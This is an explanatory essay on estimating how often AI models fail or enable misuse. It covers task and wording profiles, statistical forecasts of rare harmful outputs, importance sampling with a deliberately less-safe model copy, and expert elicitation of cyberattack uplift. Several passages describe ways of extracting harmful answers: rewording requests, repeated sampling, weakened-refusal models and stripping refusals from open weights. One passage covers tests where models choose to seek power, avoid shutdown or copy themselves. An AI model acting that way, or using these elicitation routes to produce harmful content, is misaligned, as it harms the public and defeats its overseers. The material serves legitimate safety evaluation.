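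Sonnet's stability also depends on which two tasks the test compared. With the datasets' own proportions, it scored about 87% on reasoning and 48% on coding. If 80% of its use moved from reasoning to coding, its success rate would fall by about 31 percentage points, more than GPT-4o lost. Similar scores on two reading tests are little evidence of how evenly a model performs across everything people use it for.

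GPT-4o's 55.2% is also questionable. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82.0% on the same benchmark, yet Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues elsewhere rank GPT-4o above it on RACE-H. They also report overall success rates of roughly 80% to 87% for all four models, but the scores they list for GPT-4o average about 68% under the same weights. At least one of these results must be wrong. The arithmetic still works, but the example is poor evidence about GPT-4o.

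A wrong profile does not always make the estimate much worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the true success rate was 58.6% and the true profile was known. With 1,000 to 10,000 tests in each subdomain, the HiBayES model's estimate was off by 0.7 percentage points when it used the true profile, and by 0.5 points when it used shares based on dataset size. The wrong shares happened to produce nearly the same average as the true ones. That can happen when errors in the shares cancel out, but an assessor who doesn't know the true profile can't tell whether they have.

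All the profiles in these experiments were illustrative. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no usage data, so they used dataset sizes instead, which they warn is unsuitable for real deployments. Zhao, who helped develop HIP-LLM, makes the same point about the reading tests. An assessor can use HIP-LLM to work out what follows from a profile, but has to get the profile from somewhere else.

### Trying again and asking differently

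The mix of tasks doesn't capture how people go about each one, such as whether they try again after a wrong answer. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 on 257 MBPP problems. It solved 47.1% on the first attempt, and 49.4% when a pass on any of three attempts counted as success.

If the attempts had been independent, each with a 47.1% chance of success, three attempts would have solved about 85% of the problems. So the failures depended mostly on the problem, and repeating the request in the same words hardly helped. Rewording the request can make a much larger difference.

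Zhao separates how often a task occurs from how its users phrase it. The operational profile gives the first, as a probability P(d) for each task d. A second distribution, which he writes K_u, gives the share of each wording x among the ways that a group of users u asks for that task. The failure probability then needs a sum inside the sum:

failure probability = Σ P(d) × [ Σ K_u(x | d) × F(x) ]

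The outer sum runs over tasks and the inner one over the wordings of each task. F(x) is the chance that the system fails on wording x. For conventional software it was 0 or 1, but a chatbot can give different answers to the same wording, so here it can be any value from 0 to 1.

Testers of traditional programs can often ignore the inner sum. In Zhao's example, a calculator that discards spaces gives the same answer to "17+25" however the user spaces it. But a language model may answer one request correctly and another incorrectly, even when the two mean the same thing to a person.

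Suppose, in an invented example, that people ask a chatbot for the standard dose of a drug in three ways. It fails on 1% of questions in full sentences, 4% of those with just a few keywords, and 20% of those that misspell the drug's name. Hospital staff use the three forms in the proportions 80%, 15% and 5%, and members of the public in the proportions 30%, 40% and 30%. The failure probability is then 2.4% for the staff and 7.9% for the public, although both groups ask for the same thing equally often. A benchmark written only in full sentences would give 1% for both groups, because using a single wording in effect gives that wording a share of 100%.

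Zhao assigns two wordings to the same task only if the same answers are acceptable for both. A misspelt drug name doesn't change the task if it's clear which drug the user means. Leaving out a child's weight may change the task, because the right response could then be to ask for it. Similar wording isn't enough to show that two questions belong to the same task, and neither is closeness in the numerical representations that language models use for text.

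The assessor has some choice in where to draw the line between tasks. Dose questions could be one task with many wordings, or English and Spanish dose questions could be two separate tasks. The total is the same either way if the shares are right. But if the test questions are a random sample of real messages, correcting for wording would count the variation twice and distort the result, because the sample already contains users' wordings in the right proportions.

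### How much wording can matter

The best-known measurement, now old, comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They gave LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, the same tasks in prompts that differed in format but not in meaning. The prompts included a few solved examples before the question. They report that accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats, and that the choice of format could affect how models compared with each other.

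That is the largest difference they found, so it is a bad case, and it doesn't show how many people use the worst format. If a format lowers the success rate by 76 points and 1% of requests use it, the average success rate falls by 0.76 points. If half of requests use it, the average falls by 38 points. Developers who send every request through one fixed template can test that template to see how well it performs. For an open chat window, somebody has to look at what people type to learn how common each format is.

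Newer models may be less sensitive to wording. Zhao cites a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues of models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. Models with further training to follow instructions were more often correct and more stable across prompts. They also avoided fewer questions and more often gave plausible wrong answers, some of which human participants failed to notice. Greater stability would lower the part of the failure rate that comes from wording, but an assessor who relies on users to catch mistakes might have to raise the estimated share that users miss. Even a small effect of wording can matter for rare failures, since a paraphrase can change the probability of a harmful output.

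In many current systems, the user's words are only part of the input. With retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up documents and passes them to the model along with the question. *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025) points out that irrelevant features, such as formatting and style, also occur in the retrieved documents and change from one query to the next. A fixed template for the question doesn't control them. Zhao therefore includes alternative retrieved passages, language, attachment layout and the order of the context among the things K_u may need to describe.

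To estimate these shares, he suggests studying how users edit their requests, collecting different wordings of the same request from real use, and asking people to phrase a given task themselves. Testers can also have a language model write hundreds of paraphrases much more cheaply, but this doesn't show how often people use each one.

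## Rare failures and the number of uses

A failure caused by a wording that one user in a million chooses hardly affects an average success rate. But a system with enough users will receive that wording every day, and a single occurrence of some kinds of failure could do great harm.

Suppose a system fails once in a million uses and people use it a million times a day. The expected number of failures is one a day. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is about 63%, because some days have two or three failures and others have none. For n independent uses with failure probability p:

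chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example in a footnote, but equates the chance of at least one failure with the expected number of failures. This approximation is accurate only when the expected number is well below one.

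Harm from wrong drug doses grows with the number of failures, so a risk estimate should use the expected number. If the failure is giving instructions that help someone build a weapon, one may be enough to cause the harm, and a developer would want to know the chance of at least one.

Real volumes are far above a million a day. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1.2 billion, as of an OpenAI press briefing in December 2026. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. At the same rate per user, 1.2 billion users would send about 4.3 billion a day. The volume can also change quickly. In December 2024 it was 1 billion a day, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI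 lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count*.

At 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, a failure that happens once in a million messages happens 2,500 times a day. To keep the chance of any failure on a given day below 5%, the failure probability would have to be under about 1 in 50 billion. By the 3/n rule, supporting that claim would take nearly 150 billion tests without a failure, which is about two months of ChatGPT's traffic.

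### Measuring how close each query comes to failing

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from each test query so that they need only a few hundred or a few thousand. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a model might refuse a request 999 times and comply the next time. A test that takes only one answer to that request would almost certainly record a pass.

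Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, instead estimate the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call the query's elicitation probability. This is F(x) in Zhao's formula, the chance that the system fails on wording x. With it, a tester can tell a query that fails once in 100 attempts from one that fails once in a billion, even if both passed when tried once.

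They use these probabilities to forecast three quantities for a larger set of n queries:

- the highest elicitation probability among them, which they call the worst-query risk
- the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%
- the chance that at least one query produces the behaviour when the model answers each query once, which they call the aggregate risk.

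The total risk across many queries can be high even if the risk from the worst single query is low. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

### Extrapolating to more queries

The queries most likely to fail may be too rare to appear in a small test set. To estimate how bad they are, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

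score = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises as p rises. They then take the ten highest scores in the test set and fit a straight line to them:

ln(share of queries with at least this score) = a × score + b

Here a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. To find the score that only one query in n reaches, they set the share to 1/n and solve:

score reached by 1 query in n = −(ln n + b) / a

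(Their paper prints a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from the line above it.) Reversing the conversion gives the forecast of the highest elicitation probability among n queries:

p = exp(−exp(−score))

Suppose, for example, that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 1,000,000 (10^−6), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000 (10^−4). Making the query ten times rarer reduces the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the fitted line, each further factor of ten in rarity reduces what remains by another third.

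| One query in | Has an elicitation probability of at least |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

If the line holds all the way up, the average failure probability in this example is about 1.3 in a million, and about 90% of it comes from the top 0.1% of queries. A test set of 1,000 queries would contain about one of those, so averaging the measured probabilities would usually give a figure that is much too low.

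The straight line is an assumption. Under fairly broad conditions, the maximum of many independent draws provably tends towards one of three types of distribution, and the line follows if the scores lead to the type called Gumbel. Jones and colleagues support that choice by analogy with the scaling laws for training language models, in which performance improves predictably with more computing power. They reason that searching through more queries resembles using more computation for optimisation. The analogy makes the choice plausible but doesn't prove it, and they suggest that later work could check which of the three types fits each case.

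### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues wrote 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with weakened refusals write 100,000 queries for each question, and removed the queries that contained the key word of the answer. They split the remaining queries into small test sets and large "deployment" sets, made forecasts from the test sets and checked them against the deployment sets. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them.

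Because sampling thousands of answers per query would have taken a lot of computation, the researchers mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, or a key word within it. They could calculate this from the model's word probabilities. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted those that contained the key word.

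Jones and colleagues also tested ordinary use, with no attempt at misuse. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions under each prompt, with one option being to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere, and measured how likely it was to choose that option.

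For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores rather than only the top ten. They report errors in powers of ten, and the last two columns here give them as factors.

| Forecast | Test queries | "Deployment" queries | Average error, top-ten line | Average error, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst query, specific harmful sentence | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | about 50-fold | about 250-fold |
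| Chance of at least one such sentence | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | about 20-fold | about 330-fold |
| Worst query, sampled answers | 100 to 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | about 1.5-fold | no forecast possible |
| Worst system prompt, multiple choice | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | about 1.1-fold | about 1.3-fold |

The top-ten line did better in every row, but a 50-fold average error is still large for a number that might go into a risk estimate. The errors also varied widely. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that percentage covers the same forecasts as the 50-fold average, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Going from 100 to 1,000 test queries cut the top-ten line's average error by a factor of nearly five, while the normal distribution hardly improved.

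The multiple-choice errors look tiny partly because many of the probabilities were already high in the test set. The error was about 1.5-fold for questions on which no test prompt had raised the probability above 50%, which are the questions a developer would need to forecast.

A forecast that is too low is worse for safety than one that is too high. For the harmful sentences, forecasts from the top-ten line were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution.

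The "deployment" sets were at most about a thousand times larger than the test set. Nobody has checked the method over a millionfold extrapolation, such as from 1,000 queries to a billion. Jones and colleagues think it could extend to billions of queries, because the line on a logarithmic plot would only have to continue a little further. In an experiment on choosing between two models to write red-team queries, their forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the bias grew as they forecast further ahead.

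### Estimating rare answers with a less safe copy

The method requires elicitation probabilities. The probability of one chosen sentence is a poor substitute for the probability of any harmful answer, which Angell and colleagues worked on measuring with little compute.

The researchers first showed that harmful answers were more widespread than a normal test suggests. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. They started with one answer per request, with the model always choosing the most likely next word. Then they sampled 10,000 answers per request and had another language model judge them all.

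| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% is a share of requests, so it doesn't mean that Llama-3.1-8B gives harmful answers 74% of the time. A request that produces one harmful answer in 10,000 counts as much as one that produces 5,000. The judge's mistakes also add up over 10,000 answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear in the last column even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge is more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers, of which it can have wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000.

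Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is slow, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which Zhao recommends for choosing test inputs. Here they apply it to a model's answers. They alter the model's internal activity so that it refuses less often, sample answers from this less safe version, and correct for the change:

estimated probability of harm = average over samples of [h × (probability of the answer under the original model ÷ its probability under the altered model)]

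Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model gives the same answer once in ten. In 500 samples, the altered model gives it about 50 times. Each of those counts for 1/1,000, because the original is a thousand times less likely to give that answer, so the estimate for the original is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original instead, there would be no harmful answers 95% of the time.

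The altered model has to fail in the same ways as the original. If it mostly gives harmful answers that the original would hardly ever give, those answers get tiny weights, and the estimate depends on the few samples that happen to get large ones. Angell and colleagues therefore search for an altered version that is less safe but still close to the original. They report that this method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, in a trial with 20 leading questions for each.

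Their technique requires access to the model's weights, so developers can use it but most outside testers of a closed model can't. The five models are also much smaller than the ones behind leading chatbots, so the percentages may not apply to those larger models.

### Paraphrases and the worst unseen query

A more efficient way to measure each query let Angell and colleagues test how much wording matters for rare failures. They had xAI's Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and found that rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but an estimated 28% chance with the worst of the 25 paraphrases.

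If users chose each of those 25 paraphrases equally often and the other 24 were harmless, the average failure probability would be about 1.1%, roughly 90,000 times the probability for the original wording.

The high estimates can be checked by sampling many answers, but the very low ones are hard to check this way. For each of 100 of the requests, Angell and colleagues sampled 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to its worst paraphrase. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer was 11% with the original wording and 61% with the worst paraphrase.

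They describe the paraphrases as generally equivalent to the originals, but some are milder. In one original, a customer wants to "trick" a shop into a refund by disputing a card payment. In the paraphrase, the customer doesn't mention a trick and asks how to proceed legally. By Zhao's criterion these could be two different tasks, because an acceptable answer to the second might not be acceptable for the first. Some of the measured effect of wording may therefore come from differences in meaning.

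Angell and colleagues next ask how likely it is that a batch of n unseen queries will include one whose probability of harm exceeds a threshold τ. If F(τ) is the share of queries at or below the threshold:

chance that at least one of n queries exceeds τ = 1 − F(τ)^n

If 1% of queries exceed the threshold, a batch of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one. The researchers estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases, and their predictions of the worst case among the other 70% were close.

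Angell and colleagues had an easier task than Jones and colleagues because their unseen set was only about 2.3 times as large as their test set. They took F directly from the test results without fitting a tail, so if no test query exceeds the threshold, F is 1 and the formula gives a chance of zero however large n is. They suggest combining their estimates with Jones and colleagues' extrapolation, which would address this problem.

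Their split also made the unseen queries less new than they sound. If they assigned the 7,725 paraphrases individually at random, as their description suggests, almost every request had paraphrases in both the test set and the unseen set. A harder test would have kept all 25 paraphrases of a request in the same set.

### More queries of the same kind

Jones and colleagues drew both their test queries and their "deployment" queries from one set of machine-written queries, and Angell and colleagues drew both from one set of paraphrases. The results are therefore evidence about what happens when people ask more questions of the same kind, but not about what happens when they ask different kinds of questions.

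Jones and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. They argue that scale causes failures even when the kind of query stays the same, so it makes sense to study scale separately from changes in queries. I think that is reasonable, but a developer needs to account for both. Jones and colleagues hope that for many risks "historical queries are representative of future ones", in which case developers could take test queries from past use, such as recorded conversations, or run a small beta test. They concede that a beta test can't capture changes over time, that adversaries may adapt to the model, and that people may use a more capable model in new settings.

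A small change in use can distort a forecast most in the tail, among the rare queries most likely to fail. In the invented example above, the forecast average was 1.3 failures per million uses. Suppose a new kind of query appears that makes up one use in 10,000 and fails half the time. It adds 50 failures per million, nearly forty times the forecast. Even if that kind of query had existed all along, a random test set of 1,000 would have missed it about 90% of the time, and nobody could have detected it from the line through the other queries' scores. So even when the test queries are drawn from real use, the worst of them have to resemble the much rarer queries that the test misses. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

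In practice, the amount and kind of use change together. United Nations University reports that the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to over 70% in a year. OpenAI found that after six months users sent 50% more messages a day than when they signed up, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. A forecast that only raises n would miss the change in the kind of use.

Jones and colleagues propose studying how well their forecasts hold up when use changes, and trying more natural queries. They also suggest running the method after release. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability seen so far and refit the line as queries come in, so that the forecast depends less on the original test set. Angell and colleagues had chosen prompts that were likely to cause trouble, so they propose modeling ordinary users' prompts and estimating failure rates on those.

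### When queries are not independent

The formulas for the chance of at least one failure and for the worst unseen query both multiply probabilities, which is valid only if the queries are independent. Real queries often aren't independent, since thousands of people may use an app that sends the same request every time, or copy a prompt from the same website.

Suppose a million daily uses come in 1,000 groups of 1,000, and the uses in each group either all fail or all succeed. Each group has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. The expected number of failures is still one a day, because expected numbers add up whether or not the events are independent. But the chance of any failure on a given day falls from 63%, if uses fail independently, to 0.1%, and when failures occur, they affect 1,000 people at once. That might be much worse than 1,000 failures spread over three years if, for example,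 all the people affected needed the same hospital.

Uncertainty about the failure probability has a similar effect, because every use shares the same model. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model never fails in a particular way and a 50% chance that it fails twice in a million uses. The average is one in a million, as before. But the chance of at least one failure in ten million uses is about 50%, while the formula for independent failures gives 99.995% at the average rate. Using a single best estimate in the formula can therefore make a failure look almost certain when the developer doesn't know whether it can happen.

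In both examples, dependence makes a failure-free day more likely. It can also raise the number of failures if one failure changes what people ask next. Suppose a shortcut for summarising medical letters drops the dose half the time, and one person uses it every ten days. It will fail once every 20 days on average. If that person posts it online and 1,000 others try it the next day, there will be about 500 failures that day. No test on the earlier queries could have predicted this, because only the shortcut's popularity changed.

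Dependence also weakens the test evidence. As with Miller's clusters of questions about one passage, 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests provide less evidence than 7,725 independent tests would.

Messages within a conversation depend on each other most directly, since people respond to the chatbot's last answer. Both sets of experiments used single queries, but Angell and colleagues propose extending theirs with a simulated user that reads each answer and writes the next message. The estimate would then depend on how closely the simulated user's replies resemble those of real people.

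## Deliberate misuse and the number of people who attempt it

The discussion so far has assumed that users run into failures by accident. Someone who wants an AI system's help with a crime looks for failures deliberately, so a profile of ordinary use does not predict well how often that person will find one.

If a model answers a harmful request once in 10,000 attempts, a curious user who asks once will almost certainly get a refusal. Someone who sends the same request 10,000 times will probably get at least one answer, and may only need one. People who misuse a system also learn from its refusals. If they find a wording that works half the time, they will keep using it and perhaps share it, so the average success rate across all users' wordings understates theirs. Anyone with the weights of an open model can also train it further until it stops refusing, and the developer's tests don't cover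 the modified model.

An assessor could include people who deliberately misuse the system in the operational profile, but would have to guess their share of use, and these people would change their inputs whenever the developer blocked one. Counting failures per use also misses some misuse. If a chatbot correctly explains a piece of code to someone who plans to rob a company with it, the chatbot hasn't failed by any ordinary definition. For misuse, it makes more sense to count attempted crimes than uses of a chatbot.

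### Attempts and successes

The chain from test to risk then becomes:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

An analyst works this out once for actors without AI and once for actors with it. The difference is the risk that AI adds.

Suppose 1,000 people each attempt some crime twice a year, and an AI system raises their chance of success from 1% to 2%. The number of successes rises from 20 to 40 a year, so AI adds 20. If there are 10,000 such people, it adds 200. Each of the other rows in this table changes one other assumption from the first row.

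| Assumption about the actors | Successes a year without AI | Successes a year with AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 actors, two attempts each | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 10,000 actors, two attempts each | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| AI attracts another 1,000 actors | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| AI lets each actor make six attempts | 20 | 120 | 100 |
| Only one actor in five gets to use the AI system | 20 | 24 | 4 |

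A capability test can inform only the rise from 1% to 2%. That rise is the same for everyone who uses the system in all five rows, yet the number of added successes ranges from 4 to 200. Even the rise is hard to estimate from a test, because the test measures how the model performs on the testers' tasks, while the formula depends on what criminals would achieve with the model.

### A pilot with five puzzles

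SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has tried to estimate these numbers by asking experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot based on a scenario in which a criminal group breaks into a large American company's systems and steals data or money. The scenario has six parts: the number of groups, their attempts per year, three steps that must all succeed, and the damage. The pilot covered only one of the three steps, in which the group develops malicious software and gets it working on the company's systems.

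The test results came from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles taken from competitions. It records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle. The researchers picked five puzzles that had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each one, they asked cybersecurity experts how likely the group would be to succeed at the step if this was the hardest puzzle its AI model could solve. They told the experts to start from a 25% chance of success without AI, a figure professional forecasters had given in another study.

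The experts met online for two hours in two groups. They had 15 minutes per puzzle to read about it, write down an estimate, discuss it with their group and revise it. The researchers invited twenty people, and nine attended. Two left halfway through, and the researchers dropped the answers of another two who had misunderstood the question, so the estimates for the three hardest puzzles come from five people. The averages below are calculated from the individual estimates the researchers published.

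| Fastest human time for the hardest puzzle the model can solve | Group A's average | Group B's average | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 7 |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 7 |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 5 |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 5 |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 5 |

Murray and colleagues conclude that the models of the time raised the chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%. But none of the five experts' final estimates for the hardest puzzle fell within that last range. Two experts said 38%, two said 70% and one said 75%, and nobody reconciled the low estimates with the high ones.

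The two groups had the same information about the model but disagreed about the criminals and their work. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real operations involve many connected problems that no single puzzle resembles, and that few people know how to use a language model well. The participants also wanted to know how strong the company's defences were, how good the average group was at using AI and how much time the group had. The scenario didn't specify these details, so each expert made their own assumptions.

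If the other parts of the scenario stay the same, a successful attack is about 1.5 times as likely at Group B's 38% as it would be without AI, and nearly 2.9 times as likely at Group A's 72%. The added risk is more than three times as large under Group A's view, and this difference comes from disagreement over one of the scenario's six parts.

Five estimates also contain less information than they would if the experts had worked alone. In Group B, the two remaining experts gave identical final answers for each of the three hardest puzzles. Some participants said that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty had inclined them to raise their estimate each time. But discussion helped with misreadings. One expert put the chance at 75% for the easiest puzzle, then revised it to 30% after talking to the others.

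### From one step to nine scenarios

Nine months later, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a procedure for estimating whole scenarios:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the steps that must succeed, and the damage.
3. Estimate each of these for attackers who have no useful AI.
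4. Choose a benchmark that seems relevant to each part.
5. Ask experts how each part would change if a model could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers into a distribution for the yearly damage.

The fifth step uses a form of Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them, and then estimate again. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for each part from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values, repeating this many times. The result shows how uncertain the experts are about the average yearly damage and how far they disagree about it.

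*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack. The attackers range from an amateur with a budget of $1,000 to a leading state's top cyber unit, and the paper measures harm in dollars. The figures for attacks without AI come from crime statistics, case studies and industry reports, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each scenario. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe checking such a review by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three. This is some evidence that reviewers catch gross errors, but it comes from one reviewer, who may have missed smaller ones.

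The researchers asked human experts about AI's effect in only one of the nine scenarios, in which criminals lock up a small company's data and demand a ransom. Of the 43 experts they approached, nine agreed to take part. Each had to give 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, covering ten parts of the scenario at each of five levels of difficulty, and then go through them again after a discussion.

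The nine experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about the chance that a step succeeds. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical model became more capable. Murray and colleagues note that this may partly be because a probability can't exceed 100% while a quantity has no upper limit. Some answers also looked careless. One expert estimated a quantity at a third of the baseline without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every level of capability.

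The experts also differed in whether they allowed for being wrong. One would expect experts to give wider ranges when their guesses were far from the group's average. The correlation between this distance and the width of the range was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, with an average of 0.38.

### Language models as estimators

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of human experts. They prompted it to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, such as someone who attacks companies' systems to test their defences. They also ran it on the ransom scenario to compare its answers with those of the nine humans.

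The language model's estimates of the chance that a step succeeds were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Such gaps multiply, so if its estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were all 70% too low, their product would be 37 times too small. In the ransom scenario, the human experts' estimate of how much AI increases the total risk was sometimes more than ten times the language model's.

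The language model was therefore least reliable as a substitute for people on the factors that capability tests don't address. The five personas' estimates also varied less than the humans' did. That may be because all five were the same model, in which case the narrower spread is no reason for more confidence. In an earlier check, the language model's estimates had followed those of one of two groups of human experts, which is weak support when the two groups disagree.

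The results suggested that the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, espionage by a state and ransom demands against large companies, the estimated risk fell. The language model's stated reason was that unreliable tools could slow attackers down, but Murray and colleagues think that the way it gave ranges also contributed. For quantities, they calculate the average from a range as:

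average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose, in an invented example, that a quantity without AI has a most likely value of 10, a range of 1 to 100 and an average of 23.5. If the language model's estimate with AI keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to 5 to 20, the average falls to 10.8. The estimated risk more than halves even though the most likely value hasn't changed. The language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the researchers' starting ranges, so part of the apparent fall in risk may be an artefact.

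### Where the attackers enter

Each scenario initially assumes that all its attackers use AI and have full access to the system's capabilities, as if it had no safeguards. Murray and colleagues justify this by citing recent cases in which people got around the safeguards of leading models. As safeguards improve, they suggest multiplying by the chance of getting access. In the invented example above, changing that one assumption reduced the added successes from 20 to 4.

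Estimates of the number of attackers and their attempts are based on limited records. Criminals publish little about how they work, and mostly about their successes. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and can only report attacks they notice. Different sources give very different values for the same statistic.

The human experts then had to judge how AI would change those numbers. Some expected it to bring in newcomers or to lead more of the roughly 200 attackers in the ransom scenario to target small companies. Others argued that technical skill was not the main barrier, because newcomers must first get established criminals to accept them and victims to take them seriously. The experts also disagreed about whether a group able to attack more often would want to, since more attacks could attract the police, and scores on security puzzles cannot settle such questions about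 criminals' motives.

The scenarios leave out any new defences that defenders might adopt in response, and the researchers assume that attackers will take up AI faster than defenders will. They also chose the nine scenarios largely from crimes that were already common, so none covers a crime that only AI makes possible. For a crime that nobody has ever attempted, the number of actors without AI is zero, so multiplying that number cannot estimate how many people would attempt the crime with AI.

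More people would probably attempt a crime if it succeeded more often, but Murray and colleagues say in the methodology paper that they don't measure this link. Suppose the chance of success is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, and the number of actors is equally likely to be 1,000 or 3,000, with each actor making two attempts a year. If the two are unrelated, the expected number of successes is 80 a year, with a 1 in 4 chance that both are high and there are 180. If a high success rate always goes with many actors, the expected number rises to 100 and the chance of 180 successes doubles to 1 in 2.

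Very large attacks are also hard to account for, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average harm, and people are bad at allowing for rare disasters when they estimate an average. The researchers concede that their totals are probably too low for this reason if a few extreme attacks cause much of the damage.

The benchmarks don't always match the crimes either. The largest increase from the AI of the time was in the amateur's scenario, a fraud that relies on deceiving people by email. The language model's explanation was that AI helps write convincing messages and gather information about victims. But the researchers had found no suitable benchmark for deception, so they based the estimates on a benchmark of security puzzles and on BountyBench, which uses real software flaws.

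The researchers' step from a benchmark score to a level of capability was itself rough. The best result they knew of on BountyBench was five tasks solved out of 47. In their ranking from easiest to hardest, these were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. From this, they assumed that the model could solve all of the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of those and three much harder ones.

### A laboratory trial with novices

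A human uplift study can measure the change in success directly. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran one with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks modelled on the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

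Four people (5.2%) in the language-model group completed all three core tasks, the trial's main outcome, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. With so few successes, the trial couldn't have reliably detected a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

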